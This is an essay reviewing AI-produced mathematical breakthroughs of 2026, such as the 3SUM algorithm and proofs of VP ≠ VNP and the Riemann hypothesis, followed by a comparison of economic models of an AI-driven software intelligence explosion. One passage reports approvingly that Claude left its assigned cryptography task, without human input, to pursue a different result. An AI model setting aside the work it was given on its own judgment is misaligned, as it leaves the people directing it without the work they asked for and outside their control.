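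### A faster algorithm for 3SUM and shortest paths

The best-documented case concerns two textbook problems. In 3SUM, a program has to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. In all-pairs shortest paths, it has to find the length of the shortest route between every pair of n towns on a road map. The standard methods take about n² steps for the first problem and n³ for the second. Decades of work never lowered either exponent, so researchers adopted the hypothesis that nobody could, and used it to argue that many other problems were hard too.

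*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses with an algorithm discovered by Anthropic's Claude. The exponents in the running times fall from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. For 3SUM on a billion numbers, that would save less than 2 percent of the steps, and the algorithm's fixed overhead is enormous, so nobody will use it in its present form. The result matters because much theory rested on the two hypotheses.

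The algorithm multiplies two thin tables of numbers, one with N rows and D columns and the other with D rows and N columns. Their product has N² entries, but 3SUM and shortest paths can both be turned into problems that need only N²/√D of them. Computing those entries separately takes about D steps each, or N²√D in total. Computing the whole product by a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 takes slightly more than N² steps. Coppersmith's method splits the job into smaller and smaller products, and Claude's version skips every one that contributes nothing to the wanted entries. This reduces the total to about N²/D^0.063 steps, which is less than one per entry of the full product.

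Skipping unneeded work was not a new idea. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried it without success on a better-known set of formulas, and it does not work well with most ways of multiplying matrices. It works here because of special properties of a formula that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981, which is at the root of Coppersmith's method. Many wanted entries share the same branches, so together they need only a small part of the tree. The original step was seeing that the idea would work with this old formula, and proving it. Two leading experts had tried almost the same approach and missed this step, which is unusually good evidence that the field would not have found it soon.

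An Anthropic employee working on open problems in cryptography asked Claude, running as an internal research model, to verify and improve some constructions that rely on a related problem being hard. Claude instead found an algorithm that makes the problem easier, first for typical cases and then for all cases. The session produced 16 million tokens without human input. Leaving the assigned task for a much more important result also looks like good research taste, though a single episode could be luck.

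People did a great deal of work before and after Claude's contribution. Over several decades, researchers had developed many reductions, which are ways of turning one problem into another. They mostly used these to show that problems were hard. If a fast method for B would give a fast method for A, and A is hard, then B must be hard too. Once B turned out to be easier than expected, the same reductions produced faster methods for A and many other problems. Alman and Vassilevska Williams replaced Claude's own reduction with known ones, simplified and strengthened the algorithm, and worked out further consequences. Anthropic then had a model check the main results in Lean.

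### VP ≠ VNP

On November 23, Anthropic released a proof of a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in the late 1970s, and OpenAI released another later that day. The conjecture concerns two ways of reducing a square table of numbers to a single number, the permanent and the determinant. Both involve choosing one entry from each row, with no two in the same column, and multiplying the chosen entries. The permanent is the sum of these products over every possible choice. The determinant is the same sum with half of the products subtracted instead of added. In *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, Gil (2026) calculates that a three-by-three table of the numbers 1 to 9 in order has a determinant of 0 and a permanent of 450.

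A table with 20 rows has more than two billion billion such products. The determinant can be calculated without computing each one, so the work grows only as a fixed power of the number of rows, n. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut using only addition and multiplication. If true, this would show that two classes of problems, called VP and VNP, are different.

Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent of a table with n rows takes at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations for some constant c. A fixed power n^k equals 2^(k log n), so the new bound eventually exceeds every fixed power, but slowly. If c were 1 and the logarithm were to base 2, the bound would exceed n^10 only for tables with more than 2^1000 rows. The best known method takes about 2^n operations, so the number actually required may be far higher than the bound.

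The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow lists the proof's main ingredients in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). A variant of one of Volker Strassen's tools splits the problem into two cases, and an argument about the rank of matrices handles one of them. The other case uses diagonalization, which the mathematician Georg Cantor made famous in the nineteenth century. Given a list, diagonalization constructs something that differs from the first item in the first place, the second item in the second place, and so on, so it cannot be on the list. Aaronson calls diagonalization "the oldest trick in the book", but describes the compression step that precedes it as highly nontrivial.

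Geometric complexity theory, the main human program for this kind of problem, uses advanced algebraic geometry. The new proof uses essentially none of it and combines familiar tools in a way that specialists had not found in more than four decades. Aaronson's first impression was that the two companies' proofs use similar techniques. That would fit the evidence that different models tend to have the same ideas, and it suggests that the approach may not be especially hard for a strong model to find.

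Both proofs come with Lean versions. Fortnow warns that the proofs do not bring the more famous P versus NP problem within reach, because ordinary computers can do things with bits that circuits of additions and multiplications cannot.

### Exotic four-dimensional spheres

Topologists count two spaces as the same if one can be stretched into the other without tearing or gluing. A stricter definition also forbids creases. The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture was that any space that can be stretched into the four-dimensional sphere can also be stretched into it without creases. In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved this by constructing "exotic" spheres, which can be stretched into the ordinary one only with creases.

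Searching through candidate shapes is not enough to prove such a result, because there are infinitely many ways to deform a space smoothly, and a proof must show that none of them turns one space into the other. Mathematicians do this with invariants, quantities that are the same for smoothly equivalent spaces. If an invariant differs between two spaces, no smooth deformation can turn one into the other.

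The model gave two proofs. One uses invariants called lasagna modules, which the mathematician Kim Morrison had defined with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) recognized in the proof a program that the three had helped to develop. People had supplied the central concept and much of the strategy, and the AI completed the proof. That is still a major achievement, but it shows less originality than the 3SUM algorithm, because specialists were already pursuing this approach and might have completed the proof themselves.

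The second proof counts monopoles, which are solutions to equations from physics. Of the two proofs, only this one has a Lean version. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the Lean check covers a single exotic sphere, while the six accompanying papers argue that there are infinitely many. Morrison joked that without a Lean proof the lasagna argument might be "nonsense", and invited others to have their AIs work on one.

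### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula predicts about 37,607,950,000 primes below a trillion, and the true number is 37,607,912,018, an error of about 38,000. The hypothesis implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the limit below which primes are counted, which is a million when the limit is a trillion. Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 in terms of the zeta function, a formula closely tied to the primes. He proposed that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all the inputs at which this function equals zero lie on one line.

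On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that the proof also covers a more general version of the hypothesis. The two organizations behind Lean and its main library of mathematics confirmed the proof the next day.

Its originality is much harder to judge, because Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code without a paper explaining them. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge as writing that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". This suggests that he contributed more at the start, but it does not show who had the decisive idea. According to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026), Alpöge first said that the written version was 250,000 pages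 long. He then admitted that this was a joke, that it was really about 60,000 pages, and that he expected most of it to be unnecessary.

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". He had told Fortune (2026) in July that understanding a result means it fits in your brain so well that you could work it out again from the idea. The proof might contain a profound new concept, or it might consist of an enormous number of routine steps that no person would have had the patience to carry out.

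Landymore also mentions a rival proof by a mathematician who had worked on the problem for more than a decade and released his work early because of Anthropic's announcement. His proof is under 1,000 pages long. If it is correct, an expert was about to solve the problem anyway. Claude's proof would then be evidence of speed rather than originality, unless its argument contains something that the shorter one lacks.

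An earlier result in the same field is better evidence of a new idea. In August, an unreleased version of Claude wrote a paper on an unresolved question about the zeta function. The paper did not bring a proof of the Riemann hypothesis any closer, but the number theorist James Maynard told Scientific American that the question had needed "a new real idea" and that the AI seemed to have provided one.

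### What mathematicians found in the October proofs

On October 6, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, many of which specialists could compare with their own work. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report that OpenAI presented 63 percent as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. Of the 372 problems, 42 percent came with complete Lean proofs. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

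Roman Sauer found one of his own methods in two of the AI's solutions. The method replaces a geometric space with an object from the study of systems that evolve over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he wrote that the AI had used it in "deeply creative" ways on two problems that "could not be farther apart". The AI's originality lay in finding new places where Sauer's method would work.

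In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine called the result innovative because it used ideas from a distant area of mathematics. Human mathematicians improved on the result substantially within weeks.

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture comes closer to a new concept. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, improving even slightly on a standard method's approximate answers is as hard as solving the problems exactly. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked toward a proof for most of her career. Her husband, Aaronson, quotes her messages about it in *Shtetl-Optimized*. She says the AI invented "a completely new bizarre code" and calls the construction "alien craziness", though she still suspects that a more natural code would also work. But the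 new code is a construction within an existing theory, not a new framework on the scale of calculus. Shalyt and colleagues had found no AI example of that kind of discovery in physics.

Most of what specialists have been able to read therefore falls under Boden's combination and exploration rather than transformation, as does most good human mathematics. The Riemann proof may be an exception, but nobody can tell yet.

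Some critics deny that unread proofs are progress. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, argue that a theorem becomes credible only after people have read it, criticized it and absorbed it into their work, and that a flood of manuscripts leaves too little attention for this. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, want to reserve the word "proof" for arguments that give people insight. These are fair objections to calling the Riemann proof a useful idea today, but they are weaker against the 3SUM algorithm, which two experts turned into a readable paper within weeks. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson writes that mathematicians could do "all sorts of new things" with the ideas in the October papers once they understood them.

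### Counting the solved problems

Single cases could be lucky or unrepresentative, so djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been solved. Thirty-two had been solved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most solved in a single year was four.

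Mentions measure a problem's fame better than its depth. Authors often name the Riemann hypothesis because their theorems assume it, while an equally hard question that few results depend on would rank much lower. One proof can also settle more than one problem. The Riemann hypothesis implies the Lindelöf hypothesis, a conjecture about the size of the zeta function, so a proof of the first would count twice on a list that included both. The wave of results that djbinder describes includes work by people with heavy AI assistance, so the total does not measure what AI can do alone. AI companies also have good reason to aim at well-known problems. These caveats don't come close to explaining the jump from at most four solved problems a year to 32 in six months, but the 32 solutions may contain fewer than 32 original ideas.

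Counterexamples were a minority of the AI results in the same analysis, although people often play down the results by saying that AI is mainly good at finding them. A counterexample is a single exception that disproves a statement about, say, every number or every shape, and a computer can sometimes find one by trying many candidates. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Leech and colleagues found nearly the same share in OpenAI's October release, 78 of 372.

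This is good evidence that AI does not depend on counterexamples, but only indirect evidence about originality. An exotic sphere is a counterexample, yet proving that it is one took some of the deepest tools in topology, and a general proof can consist of thousands of routine cases.

### Speed, copies and decades of failure

Recent AI-assisted work on elliptic curves, by contrast, is a real feat of search. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ − 2x + 1, and a rule combines two of its solutions in fractions to get another. The curve's rank is roughly the number of starting solutions needed to generate all the rest. In *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*, Quanta Magazine reported in November that AI-assisted searches had raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32 since August. The searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered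 in 2006. The AI helped people get much further with Elkies's idea, but mathematicians still don't know whether ranks have an upper limit, and finding one more curve does not answer that question.

A sceptic could argue that the other results are the same thing on a larger scale. The 16 million tokens of the 3SUM session are about 12 million words, which would take someone typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day two and a half working years to write. OpenAI's 372 results also came from trying its model on about 4,000 problems. With a checker to discard the failures, even a low success rate produces an impressive list.

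But the effort per problem was modest. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI attributes almost all the results to one agent working from one prompt. Leech and colleagues put the average at about three hours of computation, or very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens, which rules out the swarms of 10,000 agents behind some earlier results. Users don't need to steer the model much either. In *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, Anderson (2026) half-jokingly advises users of the public models to paste in a link to an open problem, add some encouragement and wait an hour or two.

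In a rough comparison with human effort, each attempt of 20 million tokens equals about three years of typing. If failed attempts used as many tokens as successful ones, each solved problem took the equivalent of about 34 years. If 20 specialists each spend a tenth of their time on a famous problem, they do two years of work on it per calendar year. If the AI were only doing the same kind of work faster, the specialists should have about a 6 percent chance of solving the problem each year. But people resolved fewer than 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems in 34 years, or less than 1 percent a year.

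The comparison has obvious weaknesses. The most-discussed problems are probably harder than the typical one in OpenAI's batch, and the number of specialists is made up. Typing speed is also a poor measure of thought, although using it probably favors the AI's critics, since people do much of their thinking without words. Still, the gap suggests that the AI both works more hours than people and achieves more per hour.

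How hard people tried also varies from problem to problem. A question can stay open for decades because hardly anyone worked on it, or because everyone began the same way. In the second case, an AI can look brilliant merely because it lacks the profession's habits. heise online's *Creative solution* describes a 60-year-old Erdős problem that may have been easier than it looked, with mathematicians held back by a kind of mental block. GPT-5.4 Pro supplied the key insight, but its raw proof was so poor that it took an expert to see what the model had found.

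That explanation does not work for problems where specialists documented their failures. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried to prune matrix algorithms. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture about the limits of quantum computers in 2009, and in 2019 Aaronson wrote about an attempted proof that turned out to be wrong. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson reports that AI has now proved the conjecture.

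Breadth of knowledge probably explains part of the advantage. No specialist has read everything that might bear on a problem, while a model has at least some knowledge of almost all published mathematics. Breadth is different from speed or the number of copies, and it helps most with combining known ideas in new ways. A combination that experts had tried and failed to find still counts as original.

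### Why this may not carry over to open-ended questions

Conditions in mathematics are unusually favorable for AI. A model can practice on many problems and have each answer reliably checked, so training rewards ideas that work rather than ones that sound good. OpenAI's model used only computing time on the roughly 3,600 problems where it made no progress. If a drug company pursued ten wrong ideas for every right one, each wrong idea would take months of laboratory work or a failed trial to rule out.

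People had also done much of the work of choosing the problems. Most open problems become well known because experts agree that the answer would matter, and the statement of the problem specifies exactly what would count as an answer. A biologist who wants to understand aging has no such specification. In the 3SUM session, a model recognized a better question than the one it received, but nobody has shown that models can do this regularly.

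*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Evidence from outside mathematics fits this. OpenAI's agents still fail at more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as guessing when choosing between research proposals. These results come from different models and tests, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Better training on open-ended work could narrow it.

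The gap can appear even within a single paper. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games proof "so horribly written" that she could not read it without an AI's help. The paper cited earlier work without explaining why it applied, and many of the citations were irrelevant. Lean had accepted the theorem, but it does not check whether a paper is understandable.

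## Which advantage drives takeoff

AI research falls between mathematics and the fields where checking an idea takes years, because small experiments are quick but full-scale training runs are slow. If AI systems did all of this work, better AI would also mean better AI researchers, which could then improve AI further. Forecasters have built several mathematical models of this feedback loop, which differ in whether the main driver is more researchers, faster ones or better ones.

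### The growth equation

The models share an equation that economists use for technological progress in general:

dS/dt = a × R^λ × S^(1 − β)

S is the level of AI software, meaning how much developers can get out of a fixed amount of hardware, and dS/dt is how fast it improves. R is research input, a is a constant, and λ is the parallelization penalty. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

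Dividing by S gives a percentage growth rate, a × R^λ / S^β. If β is 0.25, then once software is 16 times better, the same research input improves it at half the old rate, because 16^0.25 is 2. If λ is 0.5, restoring the old rate takes four times as much research input.

When AI does the research, R rises along with S. In the same example, suppose software that is 16 times better also supplies 16 times the research input. R^0.5 rises fourfold while S^0.25 doubles, so the growth rate doubles. If β were 0.75, the growth rate would halve. The case where growth accelerates is called a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining speed-up of AI progress through better software, with no growth in hardware.

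The equation has only one R, so an extra copy, a faster copy and a copy with better ideas all count as increases in the same quantity. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. A forecaster has to split R into parts to learn which advantage matters.

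### Thirty copies at thirty times human speed

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden separate speed from quality once, at the start of Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They imagine an AI company that replaces each researcher with 30 AI systems that each work 30 times as fast. Research labor rises 900-fold, while its quality and the computing power for experiments stay the same.

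In the paper's simplest calculation, the 30-fold increase in copies multiplies the pace of software progress by 30^(0.5 × 0.6), or 2.8, and the 30-fold increase in speed multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5, for a combined factor of about 15. The 0.5 is the share of progress attributed to labor rather than to experiments. The 0.6 is λ, which applies only to the copies because a faster worker does not duplicate anyone's work. On the same assumptions, taking the whole 900-fold increase as speed would make progress 30 times faster, and taking it all as copies would make it 7.7 times faster. Speed beats copies here only because the calculation assumes a λ below 1.

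Using other methods, Davidson and Houlden got estimates of the speed-up from 5 to 417. Five AI researchers surveyed expected overall progress to be 2 to 20 times faster, which implies about 10 times for software alone. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, forecast a speed-up of 5 from AI that matches the best human programmers, and of 417 from AI that also matches the best researchers. Much of the difference comes from research taste, though both figures are guesses. Davidson and Houlden settled on a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found the easiest improvements.

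Progress accelerates after this jump only if r, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research labor, is above 1. This approach comes from Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, which compares how fast software has improved with the growth in the number of human researchers working on it.

Davidson and Houlden's estimate of r starts from computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers. They then adjust it as follows:

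- up to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces more capable AI
- up to 4, for improvements made after the main stage of training
- down to 3, because computing power for experiments would no longer grow
- down to 1.7, because researchers could no longer look for methods suited to ever larger hardware
- down to 1.2, because many easy improvements will be gone by then

When r is 1.2, each doubling of software takes about 3 percent less time than the last, and progress starts to slow after software has improved by a few factors of ten. Without the first adjustment, and with the others in proportion, r would be 0.6 and progress would slow from the start. So although the forecast counts everything in copies, its acceleration comes from AI becoming more capable. It uses toy experiments and studies of human productivity to convert that gain in capability into an equivalent number of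 copies, so the result doesn't show whether original ideas are part of the gain.

Davidson and Houlden put the chance of more than three years of AI progress in one year at about 60 percent, and the chance of more than ten at about 20 percent. Most of the 60 percent does not require an explosion. They attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to computing power, so three years of overall progress equals six years of software progress. At their median speed-up of 8, a company would exceed six years of software progress within a year even if the pace never rose further. The speed-up of 2.8 from extra copies would fall well short of that, and the 5.5 from speed just short.

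They do not expect a year to bring 30 years of progress unless a major change of approach greatly improves AI without much more effective compute. An AI researcher might have that sort of original idea, but the model leaves out this possibility, as well as any pauses for people to check the work.

### Slow corporations

Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), approach the initial jump from the other side. Eli Lifland is a forecaster at the AI Futures Project. The essay compares three imaginary companies, each with a total of 10 million H100-years of computing. (An H100 is an Nvidia chip for AI, and an H100-year is one such chip running for a year.)

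| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Quality of staff | nobody above today's median | the usual mix | all world-class |
| H100-years per person-year of work | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve very little in its week. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp could match that work in at most about a tenth of its year. If losing that much speed, staff and talent slows progress tenfold, gaining as much should speed it up by a similar factor. He concludes that AutomatedCorp, a company with fully automated research, would progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, and his best guess is 20.

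All three advantages change together, so the comparison cannot rank them. Copies probably contribute the least. AutomatedCorp has 50 times NormalCorp's staff, but the essay discounts this with a λ of 0.3, so the extra staff multiply effective labor by only about three. The essay also assumes that AI researchers differ enough from one another to find the best ideas. Current models tend to give similar answers, so even a factor of three may be too high at first.

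The main objection is that computing power would be scarce. A farmer with a hundredth of the usual water grows far less wheat, but a hundred times the usual water on the same land hardly helps. AI companies have presumably hired people and bought chips in sensible proportions, so cutting labor could hurt much more than adding it helps. The last row of the table shows how much those proportions would change at AutomatedCorp. For each year of thinking, a researcher there gets 1/2,500 of the computing power that a NormalCorp researcher gets, and the company also spends a fifth of its chips on running the researchers themselves.

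Greenblatt and Lifland reply that today's proportions are not special. Between 2012 and 2025, the computing power used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold, and researchers made progress throughout. Experiments would also need less computing power with better algorithms. Greenblatt and Lifland suggest that AutomatedCorp could train something like GPT-4 on 100 chips in a week.

This answer works well for ideas that researchers can test at small scale. It is weaker for ideas they can test only in the largest training runs, because a company with fixed hardware cannot do more of those runs, however quickly its staff think.

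Economists describe the difference with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, two inputs work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Below 1, adding labor to a fixed stock of chips raises output only up to a ceiling, while at 1 or above there is no ceiling. Davidson and Houlden assume exactly 1. Tadepalli cites two estimates by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu: 2.58 if all research computing counts, and close to zero if only experiments at the scale of the largest models count. Faster thinking and more copies could make up for missing chips under the first estimate but would soon stop helping under the second.

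### Research taste as the engine

If experiments are the scarce input, a laboratory gains most by choosing better ones. The AI Futures Model relies on this idea. As *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes it, the forecast has three stages. AI first takes over all the coding at an AI company, then matches the research taste of its best researcher, and then improves itself with no further need for people. Research input in the growth equation becomes a product:

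research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

The model measures taste by the value a researcher gets from each experiment. Throughput combines coding labor with computing power. Speed and copies affect throughput through coding labor, which the forecasters discount with a λ of about 0.5. The fixed supply of chips limits how much that labor can help, but the forecasters are very uncertain how tight this limit is. Their 90 percent range for progress with unlimited coding labor is 2 to 201 times the normal rate.

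Taste has no such ceiling in the equation, since doubling it always doubles research effort. This makes possible a "taste-only singularity", in which AI research keeps accelerating through better taste, without more computing power or better coding. The full model does, however, slow progress near the ultimate limits of intelligence.

The condition follows from the growth equation. Suppose taste doubles m times whenever software, S, doubles, so taste is proportional to S^m. With throughput fixed, the growth rate of software is then proportional to S^(m − β). This rate rises as software improves if m is greater than β, meaning taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find.

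Each doubling of research speed takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the one before. The published calculation uses 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m, so in the median case each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the last, and there is no taste-only singularity. With Lifland's parameter estimates, successive doublings get faster in 38 percent of simulations. In 17 percent, each doubling takes less than about 0.7 times as long as the last, the ratio the forecasters had assumed for *AI 2027*.

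Progress can be very fast without a singularity. If the first doubling took a month and each later one took 20 percent longer, six would fit into the first year and research would become 64 times faster. At a ratio of 0.7, where each doubling takes 70 percent as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into less than four months if nothing else limited them. The supply of chips would grow too, so takeoff would be faster than improvements in taste alone would make it. Lifland's median estimate of the time from fully automated coding to superintelligence is two years, and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo's is a year and a half. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo has since shifted his estimates towards a slightly faster takeoff.

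The weakest part of the model is its estimate of how quickly AI acquires taste, because the number is very uncertain and modest changes to it determine whether the model produces a singularity. The forecasters assume that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much from each experiment as the median one, or about 1.5 times for each standard deviation. An m of 0.248 then means that ten times the effective compute raises an AI's taste by about 1.4 standard deviations, while a singularity would require about 1.7. Greenblatt's guess for ability in general was 1.2, based mostly on exams, but his rough comparisons with brain size gave 2 to 6.

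Assuming that the human pattern continues beyond the best researcher is also speculative. One commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* calculated that an AI nine standard deviations above the median would have to find research ideas 50 times better than the median researcher's, and had no idea whether that is possible. The forecasters' supporting survey had 12 respondents and covered only the human range.

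Another reader argued that taste comes from experience with experiments and goes out of date as a field moves on. If so, taste cannot keep growing while the number of experiments stays fixed. An AI might learn more from each experiment than a person does, but it would eventually have to wait for new results. This is a serious problem for an explosion driven by taste alone. It matters less for the first large gain, since an AI could start with everything the company's researchers had already learned.

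A forecast can also predict extreme progress without giving taste a separate role. Thomas Kwa did so in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa applies Amdahl's law to research labor, so automating 99 percent of the work multiplies its output by 100. He also assumes that computing power keeps growing. By 2035, the typical result is 300 to 3,000 times today's research output.

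Kwa treats early taste as part of the planning that goes into coding, and ignores the effects of superhuman taste. He therefore sees his forecast as predicting when AI will automate research, not how fast takeoff will be afterwards. If superhuman taste makes research far more efficient, he writes, takeoff could be faster than his model predicts. So ordinary speed and copies may be enough to start a takeoff, while its later pace depends more on taste.

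### More tasks, and more work per chip

Tadepalli, an economist at the research organization GovAI, instead models AI progress as a combination of capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI gets done per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do. A software intelligence explosion needs both to improve fast enough, and neither can make up for the other.

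If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit how much research output can grow. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.61, his central value, AI that does half the tasks can raise output at most 5.9-fold, and AI that does nine tenths of them at most 366-fold, even if its labor is free and unlimited.

If only capability improves, the number of AI workers limits takeoff. Suppose a company has enough chips to run AI labor equal to 1,000 researchers. If the AI learns to do twice as many tasks, each task gets half as much labor, and the total stays the same. Efficiency gains work like population growth because they let the same chips supply more labor.

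Tadepalli defines a ratio, or "return", for each requirement, and each return must exceed 1. The efficiency return is λη/β, where η is how strongly better technology raises output per unit of computing power. The capability return is λμ/((1 − σ)β), where μ is how strongly better technology shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do, and σ is the elasticity between tasks. The smaller return determines the long-run outcome.

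Tadepalli estimates that efficiency, the output of a given amount of computing power, has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while the staff of the leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these growth rates is 1.07, so each doubling of research input yields just over one doubling of AI labor, which is barely enough to sustain the next round of improvement.

Tadepalli's estimate for capability is 3.45. It relies on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI completes 50 percent of the time. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli credits 46 percent of that growth to better software and estimates that each doubling lets AI do about 60 percent of the work it could not do before. On these figures, each doubling of research input multiplies the ceiling imposed by human-only tasks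 by about 11.

When Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, efficiency passed the test in 56 percent of draws, capability in 85 percent, and both in 49 percent. He warns that the data are too weak to treat the 49 percent as the probability of an explosion. He puts more trust in another result, that efficiency was the tighter limit in 80 percent of draws.

The biggest unknown is how quickly efficiency is improving. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. One of his sources implies that the computing needed for a given exam score falls to less than a third each year. Another, which counts only innovations that help equally at every scale, implies a gain of 9 percent a year.

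Tadepalli suggests that governments wanting to prevent an explosion should slow gains in efficiency rather than in capability. At his central estimate, cutting the efficiency return by 6 percent would be enough. If the return is at the top of its range, 2.52, the cut would have to be 60 percent.

### Why the two models seem to disagree

In the AI Futures Model, better judgment drives takeoff, while Tadepalli finds that capability is plentiful but efficiency is scarce. At first sight, the model favors quality over quantity, and Tadepalli's finding favors the reverse.

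Much of the conflict comes from how Tadepalli defines "efficiency". He counts doing a task better with the same compute as a gain in efficiency, because he treats doing a task brilliantly and doing it adequately with less compute as interchangeable. In his model, capability grows only when AI can do a task that previously needed a person. An AI that chooses experiments better than any human therefore adds to efficiency. So his finding that efficiency is the tighter limit does not mean that takeoff depends on running more copies of an AI rather than on its taste in experiments.

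Tadepalli's data still contain almost nothing about superhuman taste. They track the cost of reaching a fixed score on tests such as GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. That cost might not change even if AI became much better than people at choosing research directions. Tadepalli accepts that his model leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman taste.

The disagreement is over how taste combines with other research work. In the AI Futures Model, taste multiplies the rest of the work, so doubling taste doubles research effort. Tadepalli treats choosing experiments as one task among many. If it makes up a tenth of research, an AI that did it perfectly and for free would raise total output by at most 31 percent, because the other nine tenths would still need people.

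The AI Futures Model is more convincing on this point. A badly chosen experiment wastes the coding, computing time and analysis that go into it, so better choices make all the other work more valuable. But Tadepalli is right that taste cannot replace the work of writing the code and running the experiment. Until AI can do that work too, people will limit the pace.

Tadepalli also counts only the computing power that runs AI researchers, not the computing power used for experiments, which is the scarce resource in the AI Futures Model. He assumes that AI never fully automates research, whereas a taste-only singularity begins after full automation.

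| Model | What drives the loop | Ratio that must exceed 1 | Central estimate | Simulations in which it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden | research labor, counted in copies | λα/β | 1.2 | about 60% |
| *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* | research taste | m/β | 0.79 | 38% |
| Tadepalli | capability or efficiency, whichever return is smaller | the smaller return | 1.07 | 49% |

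In Davidson and Houlden's ratio, α is the share of progress that comes from labor. All the central estimates are close to 1, and every range extends well above and below it. The ratios measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. But present evidence is not enough to distinguish an explosion from a slowdown under any of the models, whichever advantage the model treats as driving takeoff.

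### Task length and originality

Tadepalli's capability measure cannot detect originality, because METR's scale includes only tasks that people can already do. The scale defines a task's length as the time skilled people took to complete it, so an idea that no expert has had cannot be assigned a length.

The tasks are also unlike open-ended research because METR scores them automatically, gives them a clear scope, and requires little outside context. Tadepalli's fit uses 96 tasks with measured times, but only 15 took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5. He uses those 15 to estimate how much research work lies in still longer tasks. When he starts the fit at one hour instead of four, the key parameter falls from 1.31 to 0.52, which would lower the capability return from 3.45 to about 1.4.

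He also assumes that an AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. Recent results do not fit that pattern. Claude found a faster algorithm for 3SUM after experts had failed to for decades, while OpenAI's agents failed at more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Task length measures persistence and reliability much better than insight. For example, the colouring argument for the chessboard takes a minute to explain, but someone who never thinks of colour might not find it in a year.

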